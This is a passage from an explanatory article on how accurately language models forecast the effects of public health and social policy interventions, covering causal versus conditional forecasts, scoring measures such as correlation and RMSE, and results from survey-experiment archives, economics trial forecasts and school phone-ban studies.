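# How well language models forecast the effects of public health and policy interventions

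## What is forecast, and how are forecasts scored?

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it is given. Since about 2023, researchers have used these models to forecast the effects of interventions before anyone has measured them, including vaccination reminders, cash payments to poor families, school phone bans and lockdowns. A forecast takes minutes, whereas a field trial can take years, and decisions in an epidemic often can't wait for a trial. Researchers can test how far to trust these forecasts by comparing them with measured results, provided those results were not in the text the model learned from.

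### Treatment effects and randomized trials

The quantity to forecast is usually a treatment effect: the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose that 45% of the people who receive a reminder get vaccinated, and that 40% of the same people would have done so anyway. The treatment effect is 5 percentage points (pp). Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the standard definition. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the intervention and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. The average treatment effect is then

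average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] over the whole population.

The difficulty is that nobody ever sees both terms for one person, who either got the reminder or did not.

A randomized trial gets around this by assigning the intervention at random. The two groups are then similar on average in age, health, politics and every other trait, including those nobody recorded. The outcomes of the group without the reminder therefore show roughly what would have happened to the other group without it, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the reminder's effect.

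A trial's measured effect is only an estimate of the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group and vaccination rates near 40%, chance alone gives the measured effect a standard error (the typical size of its chance deviation from the truth) of about 2.2 percentage points (pp). If the true effect were 5 pp, the measured effect would fall between roughly 1 and 9 pp in 95% of repetitions. Because of this sampling noise, even a perfect forecast of the true effect will show some error when scored against the measured one.

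### Three questions that sound alike

A forecast can address what will happen, what will happen if the government adopts a policy, or what difference the policy will make. The example used here is an invented country with 200 regions in an epidemic, where governments tend to impose lockdowns when infections are rising.

| Infections | Regions | Regions that lock down | Deaths per million without lockdown | Deaths per million with lockdown |
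|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 100 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| Flat | 100 | 10 | 20 | 14 |

The average region will have about 48 deaths per million, which answers the question of what will happen. Regions that lock down will average 64 deaths per million and regions that do not will average 35, so a forecaster who knows only whether a region locks down should predict those averages. But lockdowns reduce deaths in every region of the table. If a coin toss decided which regions locked down, the averages would be 42 with a lockdown and 60 without, so the treatment effect is 18 fewer deaths per million. Someone who read the gap between 64 and 35 as the effect would wrongly conclude that lockdowns increase deaths.

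The numbers 64 and 35 are conditional forecasts, meaning the outcomes to expect on learning that a policy is in place. The 18 is a causal forecast of how putting the policy in place would change the outcome. The two kinds of forecast differ when something else, here the state of the epidemic, influences both the policy and the outcome. Statisticians call this confounding.

The blogger Dynomight makes the same point about prediction markets, where people bet on events, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin does little. A market on deaths "if vitamin D is high" should therefore have a low price even if every bettor thinks vitamin D pills are useless. The economist Robin Hanson,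 a proponent of such markets, replied that the bets and the decision need only use the same kind of conditional. His reply does not establish that market prices converge on causal effects, so it does not refute Dynomight's central claim.

Epidemiologists distinguish forecasts from scenario projections. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) reserve "forecast" for an unconditional statement of what is expected to happen, and use "scenario projection" for what would happen if certain conditions held. When a modeler sets a different policy in each of two scenarios and keeps everything else equal, the difference between the projections is a causal forecast, whose accuracy depends on the model.

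Projections are also hard to check. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (2020) notes that the United States and Britain took significant national action only after Imperial College London projected millions of deaths without social distancing. The epidemic then departed from the projection, but this did not refute it, because the projection assumed no social distancing. Outcomes can be observed only under the policy that was adopted, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) builds this limit into its definition of a correct forecast. Most tests of language models rely on randomized trials because these trials measure outcomes both with and without the intervention.

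Models trained on records of what people did, rather than on experiments, tend to give conditional forecasts even when the user wants causal ones. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) showed this for four models that forecast time series such as sales or temperatures and are not language models. Bai simulated systems in which the true effect was known, with and without a hidden common cause. A model that had learned the true effect would have given the same estimate in both settings, but all four gave different estimates. For three of them, the estimated first response to the intervention was more confounded than that of an ordinary regression.

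### How a language model produces the forecast

The most common method uses synthetic participants. The researcher writes a profile ("a 62-year-old retired nurse in Ohio"), adds the text that one group in the trial would read, and has the model answer the survey question as that person would. The researcher repeats this for many profiles and every condition, then estimates the effect as the difference between the conditions' average answers. The procedure resembles a randomized trial, but it doesn't guarantee that all of a participant's traits are fixed before the experiment, because the model creates the participant as it reads the prompt.

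In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) tested GPT-4o mini on 40 grocery products. They varied only the price in the prompt, then had the model fill in details that the price should not affect. At a higher price, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. These associations are plausible in real shops, but they prevent an experiment from isolating the effect of price. Purchases by 991 human respondents fell steadily as the price rose, while simulated purchases first rose and then fell. Disclosing the experimental design in the prompt improved the simulation in every model they tried.

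Lin and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which the model infers whatever the profile leaves out partly from the intervention. It may simulate a 30-year-old man as an athlete if he talks with a technically minded fitness coach, but as someone who rarely exercises if the coach is plainer, so the comparison is between two different men. To detect this problem, they ask about traits that no intervention could alter, such as race. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated population has shifted. They found such shifts in several major families of models.

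A model can simulate individual answers well and still forecast treatment effects badly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate 59,508 real participants in a climate-communication experiment across 62 countries. The models' errors on individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as those of two standard regressions, but their errors on treatment effects were 2.10 times as large, at about 9 percentage points against 4. The prompt that gave the most lifelike answers also increased the error in the effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. All three models were small and old by late 2026, so the gap may be a different size for other models, but the reasoning still applies. An effect is the difference between two conditions, so rating everyone's support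 10 points too low in both leaves the effect exactly right, while small errors in opposite directions add up and can make it badly wrong.

In a direct forecast, the model reads a description of the study and predicts the effect without simulating participants. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used the plans that economists register publicly before they run a trial. Each question named the intervention, outcome, population and unit, and the model returned an average effect and a range without internet access. This method avoids the drifting participant because the model reads about both conditions together, but forecasts tended to be better for studies that the researchers had described at greater length.

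The remaining method uses the language model as one part of a larger simulation. Standard epidemic models describe transmission well but need data on how many contacts people have, which changes as people respond to the epidemic and the rules. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, built a system called GABLE for the COVID-19 epidemic in France and tested it with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini. For each simulated week, the language model reads contact diaries from before the pandemic, along with current restrictions and infection levels, and predicts which contacts would still take place. GABLE combines these into a contact matrix, a table of how many daily contacts each age group has with every other. The epidemic model uses the table to calculate the next week's infections and hospital admissions.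 These go back to the language model for the week after, so a mistake about behavior in the first week affects every later week.

### The scores

Correlation measures whether larger forecasts go with larger effects. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). It ignores scale, so doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. It also depends on the mix of studies. A model may have a high correlation across a varied collection because it can distinguish strong kinds of intervention from weak ones, even if it can't rank twenty similar text messages.

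Sampling noise drags the correlation down. As *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains in the setting of software tests, noise makes the measured effects vary more without making them move any more closely with the thing that predicts them. The remedy goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, states it as the observed correlation divided by the square roots of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not noise. If the forecasts count as fixed numbers, only the measured effects need correcting:

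adjusted correlation = r / √[(V − S) / V]

Here r is the observed correlation, V is the variance of the measured effects, and S is their average squared standard error. With r = 0.60, V = 4 and S = 1, the reliability is 0.75 and the adjusted correlation is 0.69. If S were 3, the adjusted correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Moss treats this as a known problem with the method. An adjusted correlation from small, noisy trials is suspect and should always appear beside the raw one.

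The share of correct signs measures how often the forecast gets the direction of the effect right. It is simple to understand, but a forecaster can score well without any skill. If 90% of the interventions in a collection help, a forecaster who always answers "it helps" scores 90%. The average can also hide errors that repeat from run to run. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) scored a closely related quantity, the share of a study's conclusions predicted correctly. Its system was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on another 18%. Running such a system more times and taking the majority answer would not correct its errors on that 18%.

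Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures distance in the units of the outcome. For n interventions,

RMSE = √[sum of (forecast − effect)² / n]

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each error, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones with the same total. An RMSE is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the no-effect forecast, which predicts zero for every intervention. It is harder to beat than it sounds because many interventions have very small effects.

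Noise in the trial results also inflates the RMSE, so Vivalt subtracts each result's squared standard error from the squared forecast error. On the questions where standard errors were available, this lowered GPT-6 Astra's RMSE from 0.15 to 0.12 standard deviations (SD, a measure of an outcome's spread that puts different outcomes on one scale). More than a third of the model's apparent squared error therefore came from noise in the trials. The no-effect forecast, corrected in the same way, had an RMSE of 0.20 SD.

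Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the forecast ranges. If a model gives 80% ranges, about 80% of the results should fall inside them. Vivalt found coverage of 65% for GPT-5.1, whose ranges were too narrow, and between 75% and 83% for five newer models. Mao and colleagues report that GABLE's 95% ranges for hospital admissions contained the outcome 96.2% of the time, compared with 71% to 83% for rival methods. GABLE's coverage is close to ideal, but its forecasts began in 13 consecutive weeks of one autumn wave and overlapped heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 13 independent tests. Coverage has to be reported with the width of the ranges, because a wide enough range will contain any result.

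### When the ranking is enough

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose four interventions have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 pp.

| Forecast | Values (pp) | Correlation | Correct signs | RMSE (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 2.74 |
| No effect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | none | 2.74 |
| Model, halved | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

If a model forecasts effects of 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points (pp) and the measured effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4 pp, its forecasts are too high by 1, 2, 3 and 4 pp. A forecast of no effect is too low by the same amounts, so both have a root mean squared error (RMSE) of √(30/4) ≈ 2.74 pp. By RMSE the model is no better than forecasting no effect, even though its forecasts correlate perfectly with the measured effects. Halving the forecasts would remove the error entirely, but the right factor can be learned only from measured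 effects, for instance from a small human sample.

A health department choosing one of ten reminder texts that cost the same to send needs only the ranking, as does a research team with thirty ideas and money to test five. The inflated forecasts above would work for both, but they must still decide what to rank by. In Vivalt's data, picking the top tenth of effects by the optimistic end of the range instead of the average would change 21% to 40% of the picks, depending on the model. A team looking for a rare large success might prefer the optimistic end, though a high upper limit can also just mean that the trial will be small and noisy.

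The size of an effect matters when a decision depends on whether it passes a threshold. A finance ministry needs to know whether a cash payment does enough good to justify its cost, and a hospital system needs to know whether a partial closure will keep admissions below the number of beds. Researchers also use the expected size of an effect to plan trials. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is meant to detect, so a team that relies on a forecast of double the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people it needs and may well conclude that a useful intervention does nothing.

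## How well do models predict survey experiments?

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. One group might read that a proposed tax will pay for schools, while another reads only that the government is considering a tax. These experiments suit language models unusually well because the intervention is a text the model can read in full and the outcome is an answer to a question.

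### An archive of 70 experiments

The main evidence comes from a study that Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans before they saw the data. Preregistration matters here because researchers who choose afterwards which results to report tend to report effects that are too large, and those would be a poor standard for judging forecasts.

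The team used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to simulate the participants in each experiment. Each prompt described a hypothetical American, with traits such as age, race and political party, then gave the text that one experimental group read, and ended with the survey question. The team averaged GPT-4's answers over many profiles and prompt versions before comparing groups.

Averaging over many prompts helps because the wording of a prompt affects the answer. If wording typically shifted a simulated effect by 8 percentage points (pp) in a random direction, averaging over 16 independent wordings would cut that error to 2 pp, but it would not reduce an error that all 16 wordings share.

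GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects. In an earlier version of the study, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues titled *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the correlation was 0.85 across 476 effects and 105,165 participants. It was no lower for unpublished studies. Effects from the same experiment are not independent, since they share participants and often a topic. But even if each of the 70 experiments counted as a single observation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 would be roughly 0.77 to 0.90.

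A forecaster can achieve a correlation this high largely by getting the direction of each effect right, because a varied archive contains some treatments that raise an answer and others that lower it. Suppose half the effects in a collection are positive and half negative, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 10 pp. A forecaster who always knows the direction but nothing about the size, and so predicts either +5 or −5 every time, would achieve a correlation of 0.87. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 is therefore not enough on its own to show that the model can tell a strong message from a weak one.

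The study also compared GPT-4 with people who forecast the same experiments. The working paper described the model as equaling or surpassing human forecasters, but the *Nature* version describes it as about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooling means averaging many people's forecasts, which cancels out many of their individual errors, so GPT-4 was being compared with a group's combined forecast rather than a typical person's.

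Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out in a commentary that combining GPT-4's forecasts with those of the human forecasters worked better than using either alone. This implies that they made partly different mistakes, since averaging forecasts with identical errors wouldn't reduce them. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a typical error about 13% smaller than either.

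Forecasts from several prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also correlated highly with the measured effects. This matters for replication because companies can change or retire a proprietary model such as GPT-4 without notice, as Bickley notes, and other researchers may then be unable to repeat the analysis. The team also offers a public demonstration that forecasts effects on American adults, but it runs on GPT-4o mini to limit costs, so GPT-4's accuracy may not apply to its forecasts.

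### The size of the effects

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. According to Bickley, its forecasts in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real effects. In the 2024 version, the root-mean-square error was 10.9 percentage points. Multiplying every forecast by 0.56 reduced the error to 5.3 points.

Multiplying GPT-4's forecasts by 0.56 cut the error from 10.9 to 5.3 pp, which removed about three quarters of the squared error. Most of GPT-4's error in this archive was therefore consistent exaggeration, which is easy to correct. But the same factor will work for new studies only if the model exaggerates to the same degree there. If it does, a team that planned a trial around the uncorrected forecast would recruit only about 31% (0.56²) of the people it needed.

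### Megastudies

A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome. Ashokkumar and her co-authors assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects in this archive than in the 70 survey experiments, but about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of experts did.

The interventions in a megastudy usually all aim to move the outcome in the same direction, such as toward more vaccinations or more gym visits, so knowing the direction no longer helps. The forecaster in the earlier example, who always knows the direction of an effect but never its size, would predict +5 for every intervention and couldn't rank them.

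The effects also tend to lie close together, which lowers the correlation even if the forecasts are as accurate as before. Suppose that a model's forecast equals the true effect plus an independent error. The correlation between the forecasts and the true effects is then

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

where σ is the standard deviation (SD) of the true effects and e is the SD of the model's errors. Let e be 3 pp throughout. In a varied collection where the effects have an SD of 6 pp, the correlation is 0.89. In a set of similar messages whose effects have an SD of 1 pp, it is 0.32. The model's errors are the same size in both cases, but in the second they are three times as large as the differences it is supposed to detect.

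Sampling noise lowers the observed correlation more among similar messages than in a varied collection. If the measured effects have a standard error of 1 percentage point, the correlation drops from 0.32 to 0.22 among the similar messages, but only from 0.89 to 0.88 in the varied collection.

The 2024 version covered nine megastudies with 346 effects and reported adjusted correlations, which correct for this noise. The adjusted correlation was 0.61 for megastudies run as surveys and 0.33 for those run in the field, where researchers measure what people do. The table puts these correlations in more practical terms, assuming that forecasts and effects both follow a bell curve.

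| Collection in the 2024 version | Correlation | Variation in effects that the forecasts account for | How often GPT-4 would pick the stronger of two interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 0.85 (raw) | 72% | 82% |
| Survey megastudies | 0.61 (adjusted) | 37% | 71% |
| Field megastudies | 0.33 (adjusted) | 11% | 61% |

A coin toss would pick the stronger intervention 50% of the time, so 61% is a modest advantage, but it can still be useful. For example, a health department might have to choose one of ten reminder texts whose true effects have an SD of 1 pp. With a correlation of 0.33, the model's top-ranked text would on average do about 0.5 pp better than one chosen at random, while the best of the ten would do about 1.5 pp better. The department would get around a third of the possible gain for almost no money, but it couldn't assume that it had found the best text.

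Pooled expert forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. A department that replaced the model with a panel of experts would probably not rank the messages much better.

### Earlier tests

Two earlier studies had found similar results with less evidence. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The average forecasts of 119 human experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. All the effects came from one research project, so the near tie between GPT-4 and the experts is weak evidence of how they would compare on other topics. The large improvement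 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a reason not to assume that newer models will fail where an older one did.

Cui, Li and Zhou used GPT-4 to repeat 154 experiments from psychology and management. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted effect sizes. A main effect is the average difference that an intervention makes. An interaction occurs when that difference depends on another factor, such as when a reminder raises vaccination by 6 pp among young people but 2 pp among old people.

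Interactions are harder to recover than main effects because their estimates have larger errors. In an experiment with two age groups and two conditions, the main effect averages the reminder's effect over the two age groups, while the interaction subtracts one group's effect from the other's. If the four underlying averages have independent errors of equal size, the error in the interaction is twice the error in the main effect. This applies to the original human experiments as well as to the simulation, so some of GPT-4's failures may reflect errors in the original findings. The weakness still matters for policy, because a government deciding whom to target needs to know how an intervention's effect differs between groups.

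### Training on past experiments

GPT-4 learned about human behavior from general text. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments with open data. Given a participant and the experimental condition, the model learns to assign a higher probability to the answer that participant gave.

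A forecaster is useful mainly for experiments that nobody has run, so the important test is on studies absent from the fine-tuning data. Kolluri and colleagues built their strongest model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. On unseen studies, its predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers than the original model's. The model evidently learned something general from past experiments about how people answer, which it could apply to new topics.

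However, the 36% improvement from fine-tuning is in simulating people's answers. In Li and Ji's climate experiment, the prompt with the most lifelike answers usually had larger errors in the treatment effects. If a message raised support for a policy from 60% to 64%, a model that simulated 62% in both conditions would be close on the answers but miss the effect entirely. The 36% improvement therefore can't be compared with GPT-4's correlation of 0.85, and it doesn't show how much fine-tuning improves forecasts of an intervention's effects.

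### Countries, treatments and behavior outside the archive

All 70 experiments in the main archive recruited Americans, and the models' training data contain a great deal of text about Americans. Bickley expects synthetic participants to be less reliable for populations that are poorly represented online, for new issues, and for fast-moving events. All three conditions would hold in the first weeks of an outbreak in a poor country. Li and Ji found large errors in treatment effects when they simulated a 62-country experiment, but they used smaller models than GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the countries and how much from the models.

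The archive also includes only treatments that fit into a survey. A respondent can read a paragraph about a school phone ban and say whether it sounds like a good idea. But an actual ban changes a child's day for months, and its effects depend on whether teachers enforce it and what the children do instead of using their phones. Accurate predictions of how people respond to the paragraph are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of the ban.

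The outcomes in the archive are survey answers, but public health depends on what people do. The drop from 0.61 in survey megastudies to 0.33 in field megastudies suggests that behavior is harder to forecast. However, the two groups of megastudies also tested different interventions, and the effects in the field may have been closer in size.

Models can do better when they only have to predict a field experiment's conclusion. The system in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* predicted results with 78% accuracy across 276 experiments from the economics literature. It was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Social norms are central to many health campaigns, since people's willingness to wear a mask or get vaccinated depends partly on what they see others doing.

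## How well do models predict the effects of economic and social policies?

Economic and social policies work through schools, employers and shops, so forecasting their effects means predicting outcomes such as test scores, earnings and purchases rather than survey answers. In the broadest test of direct forecasts of such outcomes, Vivalt scored six models against economics papers that first appeared in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs.

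### From a registered plan to a scored forecast

Vivalt searched the public registries of the American Economic Association and the Open Science Framework for study plans whose results came out in 2026, and found 39 suitable papers. Thirty-seven used randomization, and the other two examined policies that schools or states had already adopted.

Claude Opus 5 drafted forecasting questions from each plan without reading the finished paper. GPT-6 Astra checked the drafts for gaps, duplicates and unclear units. One question asked by how many percentage points (pp) a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

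The two models produced 14,103 questions, most of which had no matching number in the finished papers. A plan to measure ten outcomes for five groups at three dates has 150 possible results, and a paper will report only some of them. Vivalt extracted the reported results separately, paired each with at most one question, and rated the match from 0 to 100 without looking at the forecasts. A pair stayed in the main sample if it scored at least 60 and had no clear mismatch, such as a different time period.

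To compare effects on wages with effects on test scores, Vivalt divided each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of people with the outcome. At a vaccination rate of 40%, the SD is 0.49, so a rise of 5 percentage points is an effect of about 0.10 SD.

After further screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained, about a tenth of the original questions. These are probably easier than the questions a ministry would ask, because they concern outcomes that researchers described clearly in advance and later reported. Vivalt also favored registrations with detailed descriptions, and a ministry still designing a program could give the model much less detail.

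### How accurate were the forecasts?

Each model answered only questions from papers that came out after its training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. The model's median absolute error was 0.053 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for the no-effect forecast and 0.035 when Vivalt predicted each paper's effects from the average effect in the other papers.

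All six models could answer these 862 questions, so their errors can be compared directly. The table also shows the errors after subtracting sampling noise, which was possible for 538 questions from 19 papers.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean squared error without noise | Improvement on no effect, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 | |
| Average of other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 | 16% |
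| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 | 62% |

GPT-5.1 was clearly the weakest model, and the other five were close together. With only 21 papers, the gap between 0.0226 and 0.0213 is too small to rank them. Vivalt sees a general tendency for more capable models to forecast better, but most of the visible improvement is between GPT-5.1 and the other five.

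GPT-6 Astra gave nearly the same forecasts when it was run again. The repeated forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals and differed from them by 0.011 SD on average, while the model's average error was 0.098 SD. Averaging many runs would therefore remove only a small part of the error. Vivalt also asked the model to work from similar past studies and, in a separate prompt, to consider several scenarios. Neither prompt consistently improved accuracy.

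The forecasts were only slightly too large. A regression of the measured effects on the forecasts had a slope of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. With a slope of 0.86, a forecast that is 0.10 SD higher goes with a measured effect that is 0.086 SD higher on average. The effects from GPT-4's simulated survey experiments had to be multiplied by 0.56, a much larger correction. Newer models may exaggerate less, but the difference could also be because they forecast the effects directly or because the studies were different.

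For the five newer models, the 80% ranges contained roughly 80% of the results. The models' ranges also tended to be wider where the errors turned out larger, so a ministry could use the width to decide which forecasts most need a trial.

A few papers account for much of the total error, which is why GPT-6 Astra's average error is nearly twice its median. But no single paper determines the result, because the mean squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is left out.

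The 862 questions amount to far fewer independent tests, because 594 of the questions come from two studies: an experiment with news subscriptions during Brazil's 2022 election and a test of racial discrimination in admissions to American nursing homes. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, so these two do not dominate the averages. However, the plans for both studies contained findings from a pilot, a small trial run before the main study. The nursing home plan reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in the pilot's responses. When Vivalt removed every paper with pilot findings, 251 questions from 18 papers remained, and GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error rose only slightly, to 0.023, compared with 0.044 for the no-effect forecast.

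### How large are the errors beside the effects?

Most effects in economics are small, so a median error of 0.053 SD can matter. For an outcome with a base rate of 40%, it equals 2.6 percentage points. If a reminder raises vaccination by 5 points, a forecast with that error would be 2.4 or 7.6 points. Both forecasts get the direction right, but a program that is worth its cost at 7.6 points may not be at 2.4.

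GPT-6 Astra's typical error is around 60% of the typical effect, measured by root mean square and corrected for sampling noise. This is a large improvement on always predicting zero effect, which gives an error as large as the effect itself.

The models seem better at recognizing large effects. Four of the 36 papers came out in January, including a study of supervised Khan Academy lessons in Indian schools. Leaving out these four lowers the no-effect forecast's mean squared error from 0.086 to 0.054, so their root-mean-square effect was about 0.58 SD, which is very large. GPT-5.5's error hardly changes without them, so its errors on these papers must have been only about 0.17 SD, and it evidently predicted large effects for them. Four papers are too few to establish a rule, but identifying unusually powerful programs is one of the more valuable things a forecaster could do.

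A ministry without a language model would normally consult earlier studies of the same program. Vivalt estimated how well this works using an older collection of 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development program. Vivalt predicted each study's result from a statistical average of the other studies of the same program and outcome, such as the effect of cash payments on school enrollment. The median error was 0.093 SD, well above GPT-6 Astra's 0.053.

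However, the older programs also had larger effects, which leave more room for error. After Vivalt rescaled those effects to match the ones in GPT-6 Astra's 21 papers, the statistical average had a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for the model. This difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.12). On the larger set of 32 papers from February onward, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did significantly better than the statistical average after rescaling, with errors of 0.032 against 0.048. The models and the statistical average were tested on different programs, so a fairer test would have them predict the same studies.

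### Are people any better?

Vivalt's test had no human forecasters. The best evidence on how well people forecast comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results before publishing them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts.

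Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the measured effect well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference. A ministry forecasting the effects of a school program therefore has little reason to restrict its panel to education researchers.

People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate, but among the language models, narrower ranges went with smaller errors. These are different measures, since a person's stated confidence may reflect temperament, and a model's range partly reflects how noisy the planned trial will be. Still, a decision-maker who trusts the most confident expert is likely to do worse than one who averages all the experts' forecasts.

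These results don't show that models beat people at forecasting economic trials, because the human and model forecasts concern different studies, and some collections of studies are much easier to forecast than others. For a fair comparison, people would have to read the same registered plans and answer the same questions as the models.

### An earlier and easier test

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* gave older models a much simpler task, on which GPT-4o reached 78% accuracy across 276 experiments. For each of 1,261 published conclusions, the model chose among three statements. If the study found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the other options were that they increase it and that there is no relationship. The researchers removed numbers from the conclusions, so the test did not measure whether models could predict the size of an effect.

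Random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time, but a fairer benchmark is close to 50%. Researchers tend to draw conclusions about effects they found, so a forecaster could usually ignore the "no relationship" option and guess between the other two. The descriptions of the experiments also came from finished papers. Researchers who know their results may describe the parts of a study that turned out to matter, but when writing a plan in advance they can't know which parts those will be.

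Newer models scored higher, and each model scored higher when the prompt required it to name the decisive features of the experiment before choosing an answer. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 61% to 68%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 66% to 76%, and GPT-4o's from 75% to 78%.

GPT-4o mostly repeated its errors from one attempt to the next, so a user can't identify the bad forecasts by asking again and looking for disagreement. The ranges in Vivalt's test are more useful for this, because their width varies with the size of the error.

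### Policies that schools and states adopted

Governments rarely introduce a policy at random. To estimate its effect, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted the policy with the change in places that did not:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If soda purchases fall by 15% in states that adopt a policy and by 3% elsewhere, the policy's estimated effect is a drop of 12 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if purchases in both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. So when a forecast disagrees with such an estimate, the error may be in the estimate.

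Vivalt's sample contains two such cases, with 35 questions about school phone bans and 14 about limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. These are about 3% of the 1,459 questions, and GPT-6 Astra's results include only the 14 on drinks. The accuracy figures above therefore come almost entirely from randomized trials, but the two cases illustrate what a model has to get right when it forecasts the effects of a real policy.

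*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied American schools that lock students' phones in magnetic pouches for the day. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. But average test scores barely changed over three years, and the study rules out an improvement of more than about 0.008 standard deviations (SD). A forecast of no effect would have been almost exactly right. A forecast with GPT-6 Astra's median error would have been off by more than six times that 0.008 SD.

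The effects of the bans changed over time. Students' well-being fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year after adoption, but by the second year it was about 0.16 SD above its expected level. Disciplinary incidents rose at first, then returned toward normal. A forecast that bans improve well-being would be wrong in the first year and right later, so the question has to specify the date. In the researchers' surveys, parents expected grades and mental health to improve. Students expected less change, which was more accurate for test scores.

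Earlier studies of school phone bans conflict, so reading them all would not have given a model a clear answer. Allcott and colleagues cite research that found higher test scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, but no academic effect in Sweden. The differences could come from the rules, enforcement, students' ages or research methods.

**Limits on sugary drinks.** By July 2026, 23 American states had approved rules against buying sugary drinks with benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Standard economic theory predicts little effect on most of these households. A family that receives $300 a month in benefits and spends $500 on food can buy the drinks with its own money and use the benefits for other food.

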